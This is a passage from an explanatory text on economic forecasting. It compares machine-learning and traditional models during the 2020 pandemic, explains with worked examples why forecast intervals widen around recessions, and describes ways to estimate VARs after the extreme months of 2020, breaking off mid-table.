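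Neural networks of the kind in the UK study also extrapolate in straight lines beyond the range of their training data. The slope of those lines depends on a few extreme observations at most, so the forecast can be far too large or far too small.

Kernel ridge regression, another nonlinear method in the study, predicts from the similarity between the present month and each past month. If $d$ is the distance between the two months' indicators, the similarity is

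$$K = e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where the researcher chooses $\sigma$ by testing several values on held-back data. At a distance of $\sigma$ the similarity is 0.61, and at $5\sigma$ it is about 0.000004. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues count this among the methods that can extrapolate, since nothing formally limits its forecasts to past values. But a month unlike any earlier one has almost no similarity to any of them, so with this formula the forecast returns to a neutral value just when conditions are most extreme.

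The macroeconomic random forest, which Goulet Coulombe developed, combines trees with linear models. Instead of an average, each leaf contains a small regression:

$$y_t = x_t \beta_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \beta_t = \mathcal{F}(S_t)$$

Here $x_t$ contains a few predictors, such as the last two values of the variable, and $S_t$ contains the whole set of indicators. The forest $\mathcal{F}$ sets the coefficients $\beta_t$ based on the indicators. For example, growth might depend only weakly on last month's growth in normal times, but in recessions the forecast might be −0.3 plus 0.8 times last month's growth. After a fall of 10%, the recession forecast is then −8.3%, while the plain tree above would still predict −1.2%. A plain forest is the special case in which the regression contains only a constant.

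### The UK test

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues compared these methods on 112 monthly UK indicators and 19 US series, with data from January 1998. They forecast twelve variables one, two and three months ahead, starting in January 2008 and ending between September and November 2020. They refitted every model each month. The earliest forecasts used only ten years of data, which included no recession.

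Each score is a model's mean squared error divided by that of the benchmark, an autoregression. A score of 0.70 means the model's root mean squared error is 16% lower than the benchmark's.

The best-known result is for total hours worked, which swung more in 2020 than ever before. One month ahead, the four versions of the forest with linear parts had ratios between 0.69 and 0.78. The other nonlinear methods had ratios between 1.05 and about 1.6, and linear models with many predictors mostly did worse. The paper gives identical ratios for 2011–2020 and for 2020 alone, so it is unclear which period they describe, but the pandemic months would dominate the squared errors either way. From 2011 to 2019, the same four forests had ratios between 1.03 and 1.06, slightly worse than the autoregression.

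Goulet Coulombe and colleagues attribute the success to timing. The forests with linear parts responded to the first shock sooner than the autoregression did, relying mainly on other labour-market data such as vacancies. But the advantage does not extend to other variables or to longer horizons, as the ratios for the whole test period, 2008–2020, show:

| Model | Hours, 1 month ahead | Hours, 3 months ahead | Industrial production, 1 month ahead | Retail sales, 1 month ahead |
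|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.46 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ridge regression | 1.66 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 1.47 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Plain random forest | 1.33 | 1.03 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Neural network | 1.04 | 1.05 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Forest with two lags in each leaf | 0.79 | 1.41 | 1.52 | 1.70 |
| Forest with two lags and four factors in each leaf | 0.70 | 2.54 | 1.41 | 1.84 |

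The forests that did best on hours one month ahead were the worst models in the table on the other three measures. For industrial production and retail sales, predicting no change was much more accurate than using these forests. Extrapolating helps when a fall continues into the next month, but it produces large errors when activity rebounds, as it did in early summer 2020. Kernel ridge regression scored almost the same as the no-change forecast one month ahead, as one would expect if its forecasts became neutral in unfamiliar conditions.

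When output collapsed in 2020, most models predicted a slump in housing costs (measured by the housing part of the retail price index), but the actual drop was small and soon reversed. The forecasts were wrong mainly because the only recession in the models' data was the financial crisis, when output and housing costs fell together. One month ahead in 2020, the squared-error ratio was about 10 for the plain forest, 20 for the lasso and 59 for ridge regression. These ratios are so high partly because the autoregression's errors were small.

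The lasso's advantage over the autoregression depended on the period tested. From 2008 to 2019, its mean squared error for housing costs one month ahead was a third of the autoregression's. From 2011 to 2019, it was 46% higher than the autoregression's, so the earlier gain must have come from 2008–2010. The link between output and housing that improved the lasso's forecasts in the financial crisis made them less accurate in the pandemic.

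Only two models beat the autoregression on housing costs in 2020, with error ratios of 0.54 and 0.75 one month ahead. Both were forests with a small autoregression in each leaf and no factors, so output did not enter their linear parts. The better of the two also detected a lasting change in the average growth of housing costs after 2008, mainly from the time trend and interest rates, but its error ratio three months ahead was 7.9.

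The random forest's inability to extrapolate was an advantage for employment. Linear models with many predictors forecast enormous job losses, which a random forest could not do, but the losses never came because government support kept people in work. The version of the forest that did best for unemployment also received moving averages of every indicator. Its ratios over 2008–2020 were 0.83, 0.73 and 0.75 at one, two and three months. This is stronger evidence than the result for hours, because the forest also beat the autoregression in 2011–2019, though by only 6% to 8%.

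Moving averages also mattered for forecasting producer prices. A plain forest relied mostly on the latest oil prices. The version with moving averages relied most on the average change over six months, and it predicted the fall in the spring of 2020 without forecasting another large fall in the autumn. Here, data preparation mattered more than the choice between linear and nonlinear methods.

A forecaster in early 2020 could not have known which of these models to trust, because the successful forests only stood out after the pandemic had started. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues report detailed results for four variables. The models with the best records from 2008 to 2019 were ridge regression for employment, a neural network for hours, the lasso for housing costs and the elastic net for producer prices. All four did worse than the autoregression during the pandemic.

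The evidence from the pandemic is also very limited. It covers nine months for labour-market variables, ten for retail sales and eleven for the rest. A few months in the spring and early summer account for most of the squared errors. The study makes 684 comparisons, testing 19 alternatives to the autoregression on twelve variables at three horizons, so some models would have done well in those months by luck. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues advise caution because the period is short.

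### Regression trees inside a VAR

Other researchers have added regression trees to a vector autoregression (VAR). A regression-tree VAR forecasts each variable by summing the outputs of many small trees that take past values as inputs, and a Bayesian prior keeps each tree simple.

A single month can distort a VAR's coefficients, and using trees could reduce this problem. A tree can put April 2020 in a leaf of its own, so that month has little effect on forecasts for ordinary months. The trees limit how far the point forecast can fall, but the model adds random shocks to their predictions, so its density forecast can still include outcomes worse than any in the past.

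According to Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, Huber and co-authors (2020) used this approach to nowcast the largest euro-area economies during the pandemic. They combined monthly and quarterly data and relied on the trees to handle extreme observations. Clark and co-authors (2021) tested several versions on US data against large Bayesian VARs with stochastic volatility. They scored point forecasts, full densities and tails, and often found gains, but small ones. These VARs are a harder benchmark to beat than the one in the UK study, because stochastic volatility already reduces the influence of extreme months. If trees help mainly by handling outliers, a linear model that handles them another way should forecast almost as well, which would explain the small gains.

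### A comparison across six countries

*GDP Nowcasting Performance of Traditional Econometric Models vs Machine-Learning Algorithms*, an IMF working paper by Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn (2025), compares seven traditional methods with eleven machine-learning methods and finds that the traditional ones tend to do better. It attributes this to a shortage of data. More than half of all countries have fewer than 100 observations of GDP, and none has many more than 300. A flexible model can fit so few points almost perfectly by memorising noise that will not recur. Pretrained time-series models, which learn from large collections of other series, are one attempt to overcome this shortage.

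The paper tests the explanation on simulated economies, in which the researchers know the true relationships. In each simulation, GDP depends on five hidden monthly series, and the models use only 120 indicators that are imperfectly related to them. The table gives the RMSE relative to an autoregression, averaged over 500 simulations. The three-pass regression filter is a traditional method that extracts the factors most closely related to GDP.

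| Method | Linear economy, 40 quarters | Linear economy, 200 quarters | Nonlinear economy, 40 quarters | Nonlinear economy, 200 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-pass regression filter | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Elastic net | 0.76 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Random forest | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Neural network | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.13 | 1.14 |

In the nonlinear economy, the effect of some hidden series on GDP depends on the level of others. The three-pass filter was more accurate there than the random forest, even with 50 years of quarterly data, although only the random forest can represent such interactions. In the linear economy, the elastic net became more accurate than the filter once there were more than 100 quarters of data.

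These simulations support the claim about short samples, but they contain no crises. The size of the shocks and the relationships between variables stay the same throughout, so the simulations cannot show how the methods compare when the economy moves far outside its usual range.

Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn nowcast GDP in China, France, India, Mauritius, Türkiye and Vietnam from 2018 to early 2024, at the end of each quarter, assuming that all monthly indicators were already available. A dynamic factor model was best in two countries, and a bridge equation, which is an ordinary regression of GDP on quarterly averages of monthly indicators, was best in two others. The elastic net or the lasso was best in Türkiye and Mauritius. Both are linear machine learning methods. No nonlinear method was best in any country. In India, the root mean squared error was about 2 percentage points for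 the dynamic factor model, 4 for the elastic net and 7 for the random forest, compared with 8 for the benchmark.

The traditional models had an advantage because the researchers chose their indicators by hand, adding and dropping variables to find the set with the lowest RMSE, while the machine learning methods received every indicator. If the RMSE came from the same quarters as the final scores, the traditional models' forecasts were not fully out-of-sample. The machine learning methods had a smaller advantage of the same kind, since the paper reports results from the better of two ways of converting their monthly data to quarterly.

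The paper also scores the pandemic years 2020–2022 separately. It reports that at least one method beat the benchmark in China, France and Türkiye, which had longer and richer data, and that none did in India, Mauritius and Vietnam. These scores are hard to trust, so they are much weaker evidence than those for the full period. For India, the dynamic factor model's RMSE is 0.02 over all 25 quarters but 0.10 over the 12 of those quarters that fall in the pandemic years. If both scores came from the same forecasts, the second could be at most about 1.4 times the first, even if the model made no errors in the other quarters.

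Even the full-period rankings depend on which years are tested. When the researchers tested the models for Türkiye on the calmer years from 2012 to 2017, the bridge equation ranked first and a random forest second, ahead of the dynamic factor model. The elastic net, which ranked first in 2018–2024, was not among the top three.

### When flexible models help

Other nowcasting studies that Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn review reach different conclusions. Machine learning methods beat a dynamic factor model in New Zealand, and a random forest was the most accurate method for Dutch GDP. Bank of England researchers nowcasting world GDP found that a regression on mixed monthly and quarterly data did best in normal times and a dynamic factor model in crises. According to a 2015 review at the European Central Bank, however, dynamic factor models are more vulnerable than bridge equations to structural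 changes such as crises.

Some of these differences come from the forecasting task. By the end of a quarter, monthly indicators already reflect a collapse, so any model that uses them can beat an autoregression or a historical average that does not. This is why the New York Fed's model, which is linear, had its largest gains in the financial crisis. Such gains are evidence that timely data improve forecasts. To show that nonlinearity helps, a study must compare linear and nonlinear models that use the same data, as the UK study and the IMF paper largely do.

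The number of observations makes a large difference in those comparisons. The UK study had about 120 months of data at the start of its test and more than 260 by 2020, while the IMF paper's complete samples ranged from about 40 quarters for Mauritius to about 95 for France. Nonlinear methods were competitive for several UK variables, especially unemployment, but rarely in the quarterly data. Using monthly data only partly solves the problem of small samples, because extra months from calm periods give a model no information about recessions.

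Which model forecasts best also depends on the type of shock. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues argue that the pandemic suited models that took the shock as given and carried it forward from a variable's own past. They say such models would not have suited the financial crisis, when trouble spread from one part of the economy to another and a model needed to capture the links between them. A forecaster choosing between the two approaches at the start of a crisis has to judge what kind of crisis it is, and the models' past scores help little with that.

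## Why do forecast intervals widen when the economy turns?

A forecast interval's width depends on how large the forecast errors are likely to be. If the errors are normally distributed, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the point forecast, so doubling the standard deviation doubles the interval's width. Near a turning point, the standard deviation can rise because of uncertainty about which regime the economy is in, larger shocks, unusual values of the indicators, or disagreement among models. Errors also build up over the forecast horizon, which can magnify these effects.

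### Doubt about the regime

Suppose output grows by an average of 0.8% a quarter in expansions and shrinks by an average of 0.6% in recessions. If a forecaster puts the probability of a recession next quarter at $p$, the variance of growth is

$$\text{Var}(y) = (1-p)\,\sigma_E^2 + p\,\sigma_R^2 + p(1-p)(\mu_E-\mu_R)^2$$

Here $\mu_E$ and $\mu_R$ are average growth in expansions and recessions, and $\sigma_E$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations around those averages. The formula is the law of total variance for two regimes. Its first two terms average the variances within the regimes. The last term comes from not knowing which regime will apply. It is zero when the forecaster is certain which regime will apply and largest when $p$ is 0.5.

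If the standard deviation is 0.6 points in both regimes and a recession has a 50% probability, the overall variance is 0.36 + 0.25 × 1.4² = 0.85, so the overall standard deviation is 0.92 points. The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities and for a standard deviation of 1.0 in recessions.

| Probability of recession | Point forecast, % | Standard deviation, equal shocks | Standard deviation, larger shocks in recessions |
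|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| 95% | −0.53 | 0.67 | 1.03 |

If shocks are equally large in expansions and recessions, the interval is widest when the forecaster is unsure which of the two the economy is in, and it narrows to the same width once either is recognised. If shocks are larger in recessions, the interval stays wide even after the forecaster has recognised the recession. *Understanding Growth-at-Risk* is closer to the second case. It presents a regime-switching model in which the average and the volatility of expected growth move in opposite directions over the business cycle.

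Average growth in a recession is also uncertain, because past recessions are few and differ in depth. If that average varies across recessions with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the last figure in the table rises from 1.03 to 1.14.

When the two regimes are far enough apart, the density forecast has two peaks. In the example, if the regimes are equally likely and equally volatile, the peaks are near −0.5% and 0.7%, with a shallow dip at the point forecast of 0.1%. The dip is much deeper if growth varies less within each regime. With a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, growth of 0.8% and growth of −0.6% are each more than twice as likely as growth of 0.1%.

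A single interval does not show this. In the first of these cases, the 90% interval runs from about −1.4% to 1.6%, but growth of 0.1%, the midpoint, is less likely than either a mild recession or a continued expansion. A reader who saw only the interval would naturally assume that the midpoint was the most likely outcome, and a central bank could set interest rates for it by mistake.

There is some evidence that such densities occur in practice. *Multimodality in Macrofinancial Dynamics* (Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, 2021) estimated the joint distribution of US economic and financial conditions. The distribution was close to normal in ordinary periods, but extra peaks appeared when financial conditions tightened sharply. These periods were short because the economy usually moved quickly to the better of the possible outcomes, so there is little data on them.

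### Larger shocks

A model with stochastic volatility estimates the size of shocks as well as their direction. In a common version, the logarithm of the shock variance follows its own autoregression:

$$\log \sigma_t^2 = \alpha + \beta \log \sigma_{t-1}^2 + \tau \eta_t$$

where $\eta_t$ is a random shock to volatility, $\tau$ sets how large such shocks are, and $\beta$ sets how long they last. Nobody observes $\sigma_t$, so the model has to infer it from forecast errors.

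As a simplified example, suppose the standard deviation of shocks is either 0.6 or 1.8 percentage points, with a 10% probability of the larger value. The forecast standard deviation is then 0.80. If growth turns out 1.8 points lower than forecast, an error about 18 times as likely when shocks are large as when they are small, Bayes' rule raises the probability of large shocks to 67%. If shock sizes persist, the forecast standard deviation for the next quarter rises to 1.51, making the interval nearly twice as wide. After an ordinary error of 0.6 points, the probability of large shocks would instead fall to about 5% and the interval would narrow slightly.

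The direction of the error makes no difference in this calculation. Growth 1.8 points above the forecast would widen the interval just as much, so an unexpectedly strong recovery can keep intervals wide after a recession has ended.

If the model assumes that shock variance is constant, one large error usually widens the interval only slightly, because the model averages it with all the earlier ones. For example, if 200 quarters of errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 points and the next error is 3 points, five times the usual size, the estimated variance rises from 0.36 to (72 + 9)/201 = 0.40, and the interval widens by only 6%. An error of 9.5 points, like that of the February 2020 forecast for the second quarter, would widen it by 50%.

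Stochastic volatility lets a model react much faster, although perhaps still not fast enough. Huber and Koop (2023), in *Fast and Order-invariant Inference in Bayesian VARs with Non-Parametric Shocks*, note that a model whose volatility changes only smoothly adapts slowly to a large shock and then keeps the variance too high after the shock has faded. They give the shocks a second component whose variance can jump from one period to the next. This component combines several normal distributions, so the density of the shocks can also have more than one peak.

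### Unfamiliar indicators

Forecast intervals also widen when the indicators take values far from those in the data used to fit the model. In a regression with one predictor, the variance of the forecast error is

$$\sigma^2\left[1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_0-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}\right]$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the shock variance, $n$ is the number of past observations, $x_i$ are the predictor's past values, $\bar{x}$ is their average, and $x_0$ is the current value. The 1 in the brackets represents the new shock. The other two terms reflect errors in the estimated level and slope of the regression line. An error in the slope adds more to the forecast error the further $x_0$ is from the average.

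With 100 observations and a predictor six standard deviations from its average, the brackets contain 1 + 0.01 + 36/100 = 1.37. The square root is 1.17, so the interval is about 17% wider than it would be if the line were estimated without error, a modest effect for such an unusual reading. In March 2020, Ng's unadjusted factor for real activity was 19 standard deviations from its average. With 720 observations, or 60 years of monthly data, even a predictor that far from its average widens the interval by only 23%.

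With several predictors, an unusual combination of values can widen the interval more than an extreme value of any one predictor. Suppose two predictors have a correlation of 0.9, and the regression again uses 100 observations. If both are three standard deviations below average, the interval widens by about 5%. If one is three standard deviations below and the other three above, it widens by 68%, because past data contain almost no examples of the two being so far apart. Something like this happened in April 2020, when US employment collapsed but real income rose by about 12%, partly because of government payments, as Carriero and colleagues report.

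The formula assumes a straight-line relationship, so it probably understates the uncertainty in a crisis. Suppose growth starts at its expansion average of 0.8% and falls by 0.3 points for each standard deviation of a financial stress index, but the effect doubles beyond two standard deviations. At six standard deviations, a straight line fitted to ordinary data predicts growth of −1.0%, while actual growth would average −2.2%. With a shock standard deviation of 0.6, the 90% interval extends only 1.16 points below the forecast, even after the 17% adjustment, so the average outcome would fall outside it.

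### Disagreement among forecasters

When a central bank combines forecasts from several models or forecasters, the variance of the combined forecast is the average of their individual variances plus the variance across their point forecasts. Suppose three equally weighted models each have a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. If they forecast growth of 0.9%, 0.7% and 0.5%, the combined standard deviation is 0.62 points. If they forecast 0.7%, −0.3% and −1.3%, the combined standard deviation is 1.01 points.

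Disagreement between forecasts can overlap with doubt about the regime. In the two-regime example with equal shocks, suppose one forecaster puts the probability of recession at 10% and another puts it at 90%. Each forecast is fairly narrow, but the point forecasts differ, at 0.66% and −0.46%. Combining them gives a variance of 0.85, of which 0.54 comes from the individual forecasts and 0.31 from the disagreement. A single forecaster who puts the probability of recession at 50% would have the same variance.

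Combining different views of the regimes can also improve a density forecast. Moramarco (2021) does this for US GDP growth in *Optimal Regime-Switching Density Forecasts*, using Bayesian models that switch between regimes. Some of the views come from scenarios the Federal Reserve uses to test whether banks could survive a recession. The combined forecasts were accurate on average, and their probabilities were a good match for how often outcomes occurred.

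But disagreement alone is an unreliable measure of uncertainty. Forecasters who use the same data can agree closely and all be wrong, as most of them were in February 2020. In *Measuring Uncertainty*, Jurado, Ludvigson and Ng (2013) cite Lahiri and Sheng's result that, even if forecasts are unbiased, disagreement equals the average uncertainty about forecast errors only when no shocks are common to all forecasters over the horizon. Lahiri and Sheng found that the gap between disagreement and uncertainty in the Survey of Professional Forecasters can be large at times of important economic change.

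### Errors that accumulate over the horizon

A forecast for two quarters ahead depends on what happens next quarter, so next quarter's errors add to its variance. In an autoregression with one lag and a coefficient of $\phi$, the forecast variance at horizon $h$ is

$$\Omega(h) = \Omega(h-1) + \phi^{2(h-1)}\sigma^2$$

With $\phi = 0.5$ and a shock standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.6, the forecast standard deviation is 0.60 one quarter ahead, 0.67 at two quarters and 0.69 at three. Jurado and colleagues point out that if $\sigma$ is constant, the forecast variance grows with the horizon but is the same at every date for a given horizon. A three-quarter forecast made in a boom then has an interval as wide as one made during a banking crisis.

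Predictors add another source of variance. Suppose growth depends on its own past, with a coefficient of 0.5, and on last quarter's financial conditions, with a coefficient of 0.4. One quarter ahead, the forecaster already knows the relevant financial conditions. Two quarters ahead they have to be forecast too, and the variance becomes

$$0.36 + 0.5^2 \times 0.36 + 0.4^2 \times \sigma_F^2$$

where $\sigma_F$ is the standard deviation of shocks to financial conditions. If $\sigma_F$ rises from 1 to 3, the standard deviation of the growth forecast rises from 0.78 to 1.37, and the interval widens by 76%. The interval for one quarter ahead does not change. Turbulence in financial markets can therefore widen the forecast interval for output before there has been any unusual error in forecasting output itself.

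The full decomposition by Jurado and colleagues has four parts: errors carried forward from the variable's own past, errors in the predictors, the variable's own new shocks, and the covariance between errors in the variable and errors in its predictors. In their simplest example, the covariance appears only from the third period onwards, because by then the same earlier surprise in a predictor affects both errors.

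At long horizons, intervals are wider but vary less over time. The effects of current conditions fade, and the point forecast approaches the long-run average. A crisis may therefore greatly widen the interval for next quarter's growth but hardly change the interval for growth five years ahead.

### The combined effect

The next table combines these causes in a forecast one quarter ahead. Between the calm quarter and the turning point, the recession probability rises from 5% to 50%, and the standard deviation of shocks rises from 0.6 to 1.0 in both regimes. There are 100 past observations, and one predictor moves from its average to six standard deviations away from it. The standard deviation of the models' point forecasts rises from 0.16 to 0.5 for reasons unrelated to the regime, so the same uncertainty is not counted twice.

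| Source of variance | Calm quarter | Turning point | Widening if only this changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shocks | 0.36 | 1.00 | 53% |
| Doubt about the regime | 0.09 | 0.49 | 35% |
| Disagreement among models | 0.03 | 0.25 | 21% |
| Error in the estimated relationship | 0.00 | 0.37 | 13% |
| Total variance | 0.48 | 2.11 | |
| Standard deviation | 0.70 | 1.45 | 109% |

Together, these changes slightly more than double the interval, although none of them would do so alone. Error in the estimated relationship adds more to the interval when shocks are larger, because it is proportional to their variance. A model that allows for only one or two of these causes will have intervals that are too narrow, even if it handles those correctly.

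### Widening before the fall and after it

A forecast interval can widen before output falls only if the forecaster has some advance signal, such as rising credit spreads or more volatile financial markets. After output falls, the forecast error alone is enough to widen the interval. The two kinds of widening are easy to confuse on a chart, but only the first would have helped someone prepare for the recession.

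Many standard methods can adjust their intervals only after shocks appear in the data. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Federal Reserve Board staff construct intervals around their main forecast, either from simulations of a large economic model or from past forecast errors. Neither method responds to current signs of risk. The main forecasting models at central banks also typically assume that the variance of shocks is constant.

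Another drawback of intervals based on past errors is that a single large error affects their width for years. Suppose staff use the last 80 quarterly errors, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and an error of 3 points replaces one of ordinary size. The interval widens by about 14% and stays wider for 20 years, until the large error drops out of the window. It then narrows regardless of the state of the economy.

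Some forecast intervals widened before output fell steeply in 2008. In December 2007, New York Fed staff put the probability of negative growth in 2008 at about 15%, according to Adrian and colleagues. The average density in the Survey of Professional Forecasters was nearly symmetric around positive growth and put little probability on a downturn. Adrian and colleagues attribute the difference to the information available to the New York Fed, which deals with financial markets every day and supervises large banks. Its staff had noted high credit spreads and worsening conditions in lending between banks. In the two-regime example with equal shocks, raising the recession probability from 5% to 15% widens the interval by 16%.

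The staff's signal came most of a year before the worst of the fall, but in the same month as the turning point, when the recession began. It also depended on judgement, because staff assigned a probability to each of several scenarios. Other forecasters could not have reproduced it by running a model, and one success does not show that the same judgement would work again.

In early 2020, uncertainty about the regime fell just before the collapse. By February, professional forecasters had lowered the probability they gave to a fall in second-quarter output, which reduced $p(1-p)$ from 0.16 to 0.13. A few weeks later, a recession was almost certain. Forecasters spent very little time near even odds, when doubt about the regime widens the interval most, and the remaining uncertainty was mainly about how deep and how long the recession would be.

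Intervals that widen after a collapse can still be useful for the next forecast. An interval widened after the spring 2020 collapse would have been more likely to include the third-quarter rebound, which the point forecasts badly underestimated. But the widening would have come too late to help anyone who had relied on the February forecast.

### How much less predictable are recessions?

To measure whether economies really become harder to predict in recessions, Jurado and colleagues define the uncertainty of a variable $y$ at horizon $h$ as

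$$U_t(h) = \sqrt{E\left[\left(y_{t+h} - E[y_{t+h}\mid I_t]\right)^2 \mid I_t\right]}$$

where $I_t$ is the information available at time $t$. This is the standard deviation of the forecast error, so it is directly related to the width of a forecast interval. They estimate it for 132 monthly US series, from employment and housing to prices, and take the average. The forecasts use factors from 279 economic and financial series, and stochastic volatility models estimate the size of the errors.

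Estimates of uncertainty depend heavily on removing the predictable part of each series. If production is already falling steadily, another large fall is not necessarily a surprise. When Jurado and colleagues instead used each series' long-run average as its forecast, their estimates of uncertainty in the 2007–09 recession were higher for all eight series they examined in detail. The difference was especially large for industrial production, employment and two interest-rate spreads.

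Between July 1960 and December 2011, average uncertainty one month ahead had a correlation of −0.62 with growth in industrial production. It was close to or more than 1.65 standard deviations above its mean in 49 of 618 months, all of them around the deep recessions of 1973–74, 1981–82 and 2007–09. This clustering is more notable than the number of months, since a normally distributed variable would be above that level in about 31. Milder downturns did not bring large increases in uncertainty, so a turning point does not always make the economy much less predictable.

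Ng later extended the measure to 2020 and found a fourth such episode. Uncertainty reached a historical high in March and April and was still high at the end of the year, when real activity had recovered. This was true even after she removed the estimated effects of the virus.

The measure differs from stock-market volatility, which many economists had used as a substitute. Bloom identified 17 occasions when volatility was far above its trend, many of them outside recessions. In the crash of October 1987, for example, volatility rose sharply but macroeconomic uncertainty barely changed. Jurado and colleagues estimate that half of a rise in volatility fades within 4 months, while half of a rise in macroeconomic uncertainty takes 53 months to fade. If both declined at a steady rate, about 13% of a rise in volatility would remain after a year, compared with about 85% of a rise in macroeconomic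 uncertainty. A model that based its intervals on stock-market volatility alone would probably narrow them too soon after a deep recession.

Some of the rise in uncertainty came before the fall in output. Uncertainty had its strongest correlation, −0.67, with production growth three months later. However, Jurado and colleagues used revised data and mainly estimated their models on the whole period, including the recessions. Forecasters at the time would have had less accurate estimates of uncertainty, so this correlation does not prove that they could have widened their intervals in advance.

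### Does uncertainty cause recessions or result from them?

As Jurado and colleagues acknowledge, these correlations do not show whether uncertainty causes recessions or results from them. *Uncertainty and Business Cycles* (Ludvigson, Ma and Ng, 2021) reviews theories of both kinds. Uncertainty could cause a recession if companies postpone investments that are costly to reverse, households save more as a precaution, or lenders demand more protection. A recession could create uncertainty because governments try unfamiliar policies or because reduced economic activity provides less information about the future. A third group of theories predicts that some uncertainty raises output. If a new technology might bring huge profits and a company can lose only what it invests, greater uncertainty can make the investment more attractive. Economists have used this argument to explain the dot-com boom.

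Ludvigson and colleagues tested these possibilities with a VAR of three variables: macroeconomic uncertainty, industrial production and uncertainty in financial markets. All three can affect one another within the same month. These immediate effects involve nine unknown numbers, but the variances and covariances of the VAR's errors provide only six equations. Many earlier studies supplied the missing equations by assuming that some variables respond only after a delay. Ludvigson and colleagues instead kept only solutions consistent with their reading of history. For example, a solution had to include a large shock to financial uncertainty in October 1987, and a large shock to financial or macroeconomic uncertainty when Lehman Brothers collapsed.

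They found that a rise in financial uncertainty leads to a sharp and lasting fall in production, but found little evidence that falling production raises financial uncertainty. Macroeconomic uncertainty does rise when production falls. A separate shock to macroeconomic uncertainty raises production at first and reduces it only later.

The finding that macroeconomic uncertainty responds to recessions is the more secure of the two because it holds without the assumptions about large shocks in particular months. The effect of financial uncertainty on production becomes clear only with those assumptions, and other researchers might choose different ones.

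*Two Gaussians, Too Many* (2026) avoids historical assumptions of this kind. It uses data up to June 2025 and relies on the shocks being non-normal to separate them. Production again starts to fall about one quarter after financial uncertainty rises, and macroeconomic uncertainty again responds mainly to the other two variables. The method depends on rare, extreme shocks. Much of the evidence for these comes from the 1987 crash and the pandemic, although the shocks remain non-normal when those two episodes are excluded.

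The results are less clear when researchers replace macroeconomic uncertainty with an index of economic policy uncertainty. According to *Identification and Estimation of Simultaneous Equation Models Using Higher-Order Cumulant Restrictions* (2025), financial uncertainty then responded to production within the same month in one of Ludvigson and colleagues' own checks. A 2023 study by Davis and Ng also rejected every simple ordering of cause and effect among the three variables. Both analyses used a much shorter series for the policy index, so limited data may partly explain the conflict.

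The distinction affects how early forecasters' intervals can widen. If macroeconomic uncertainty is mostly a response to falling output, a measure based on errors in forecasting production and employment will usually rise too late to warn of the fall. Financial uncertainty is a better candidate for an early signal because production appears to respond to it with a delay, but it also produces false alarms. In data up to April 2015, Ludvigson and colleagues count seven episodes of very high financial uncertainty, including the 1987 crash, which came almost three years before the next recession.

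## How should a model set its intervals after extreme data?

A month like April 2020 can distort a model's coefficients. It also changes the model's estimate of the size of future shocks, which determines the width of the forecast intervals. The table compares six ways of handling such a month.

| Treatment of April 2020 | Influence on the coefficients | Expected size of later shocks |
|---|---|---|
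| Ordinary data, constant variance | Very large | Larger than before, for decades |
| Dropped | None | Same as before the pandemic |
| Rescaled | Very small | Very large at first, then shrinking at an estimated rate |
| Drifting volatility | Small | About as large as in the latest months |
| Drifting volatility with one-off spikes | Small | Several times larger than before, with a small chance of another spike |
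| Missing values | None | Several times larger than before, without spikes |

Treating April 2020 as ordinary data distorts the intervals for a long time. In the earlier example of an autoregression for employment growth, including April raises the estimated standard deviation of shocks from 0.17 to 0.57 percentage points, so the intervals become more than three times as wide. They are still too narrow for May, when the error was 9.5 points, and too wide for almost every ordinary month. After ten more years of ordinary months, the intervals would still be about three times their old width.

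### Rescaling the pandemic months

Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, add a single factor to a standard VAR:

$$y_t = C + B_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + B_p y_{t-p} + s_t\varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim N(0,\Sigma)$$

The factor $s_t$ multiplies the size of all shocks in month $t$. It is 1 until February 2020 and takes a separate value in each of March, April and May. After that it declines towards 1:

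$$s_{\text{May}+k} = 1 + (s_{\text{May}} - 1)\,\rho^k$$

where $k$ is the number of months since May and $\rho$ sets how slowly the shocks shrink. Using monthly US data on employment, unemployment, consumption and prices, they estimated the three values at about 17, 70 and 20.

If $s_t$ is known, dividing both sides of the equation by it gives a VAR with ordinary shocks. Least squares on the rescaled data minimises the sum of $(\text{error}/s_t)^2$, so it weights each month's squared error by $1/s_t^2$. The weights are 1/289 for March, 1/4,900 for April and 1/400 for May. In the employment example, these weights keep the coefficient at 0.50 after April and 0.49 after May, instead of 1 and roughly zero.

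The two simplest treatments are special cases of this model. Setting the three factors to 1 treats the months as ordinary data, and setting the factors to infinity drops the months. When Lenza and Primiceri treated the months as ordinary data, the estimated effects of a rise in unemployment became explosive. Dropping the months gave nearly the same effects as rescaling, so Lenza and Primiceri consider dropping them acceptable for estimating coefficients.

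The choice made more difference to the intervals. Lenza and Primiceri forecast employment, consumption and prices, assuming that unemployment would follow the Blue Chip forecast of June 2020, falling to 9% by the end of 2020 and 7% a year later. The model that left out the pandemic months had much narrower intervals than the rescaled model, especially for consumption over the first few months. The rescaled model also allowed for a faster rebound. They originally concluded that ignoring the recent data "vastly underestimates uncertainty". In the published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they say only that it "may underestimate uncertainty".

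The weaker wording is easier to defend because the 2020 study could only compare two sets of forecasts whose outcomes were still unknown. Its data ended in May 2020 and contained no information about how quickly shocks would shrink afterwards, so the width of the later intervals depended on a prior belief about $\rho$, centred on a decline of 20% a month. The next table shows how large shocks would be, as a multiple of their normal size, at this rate and two others.

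| Monthly decline | June 2020 | December 2020 | May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
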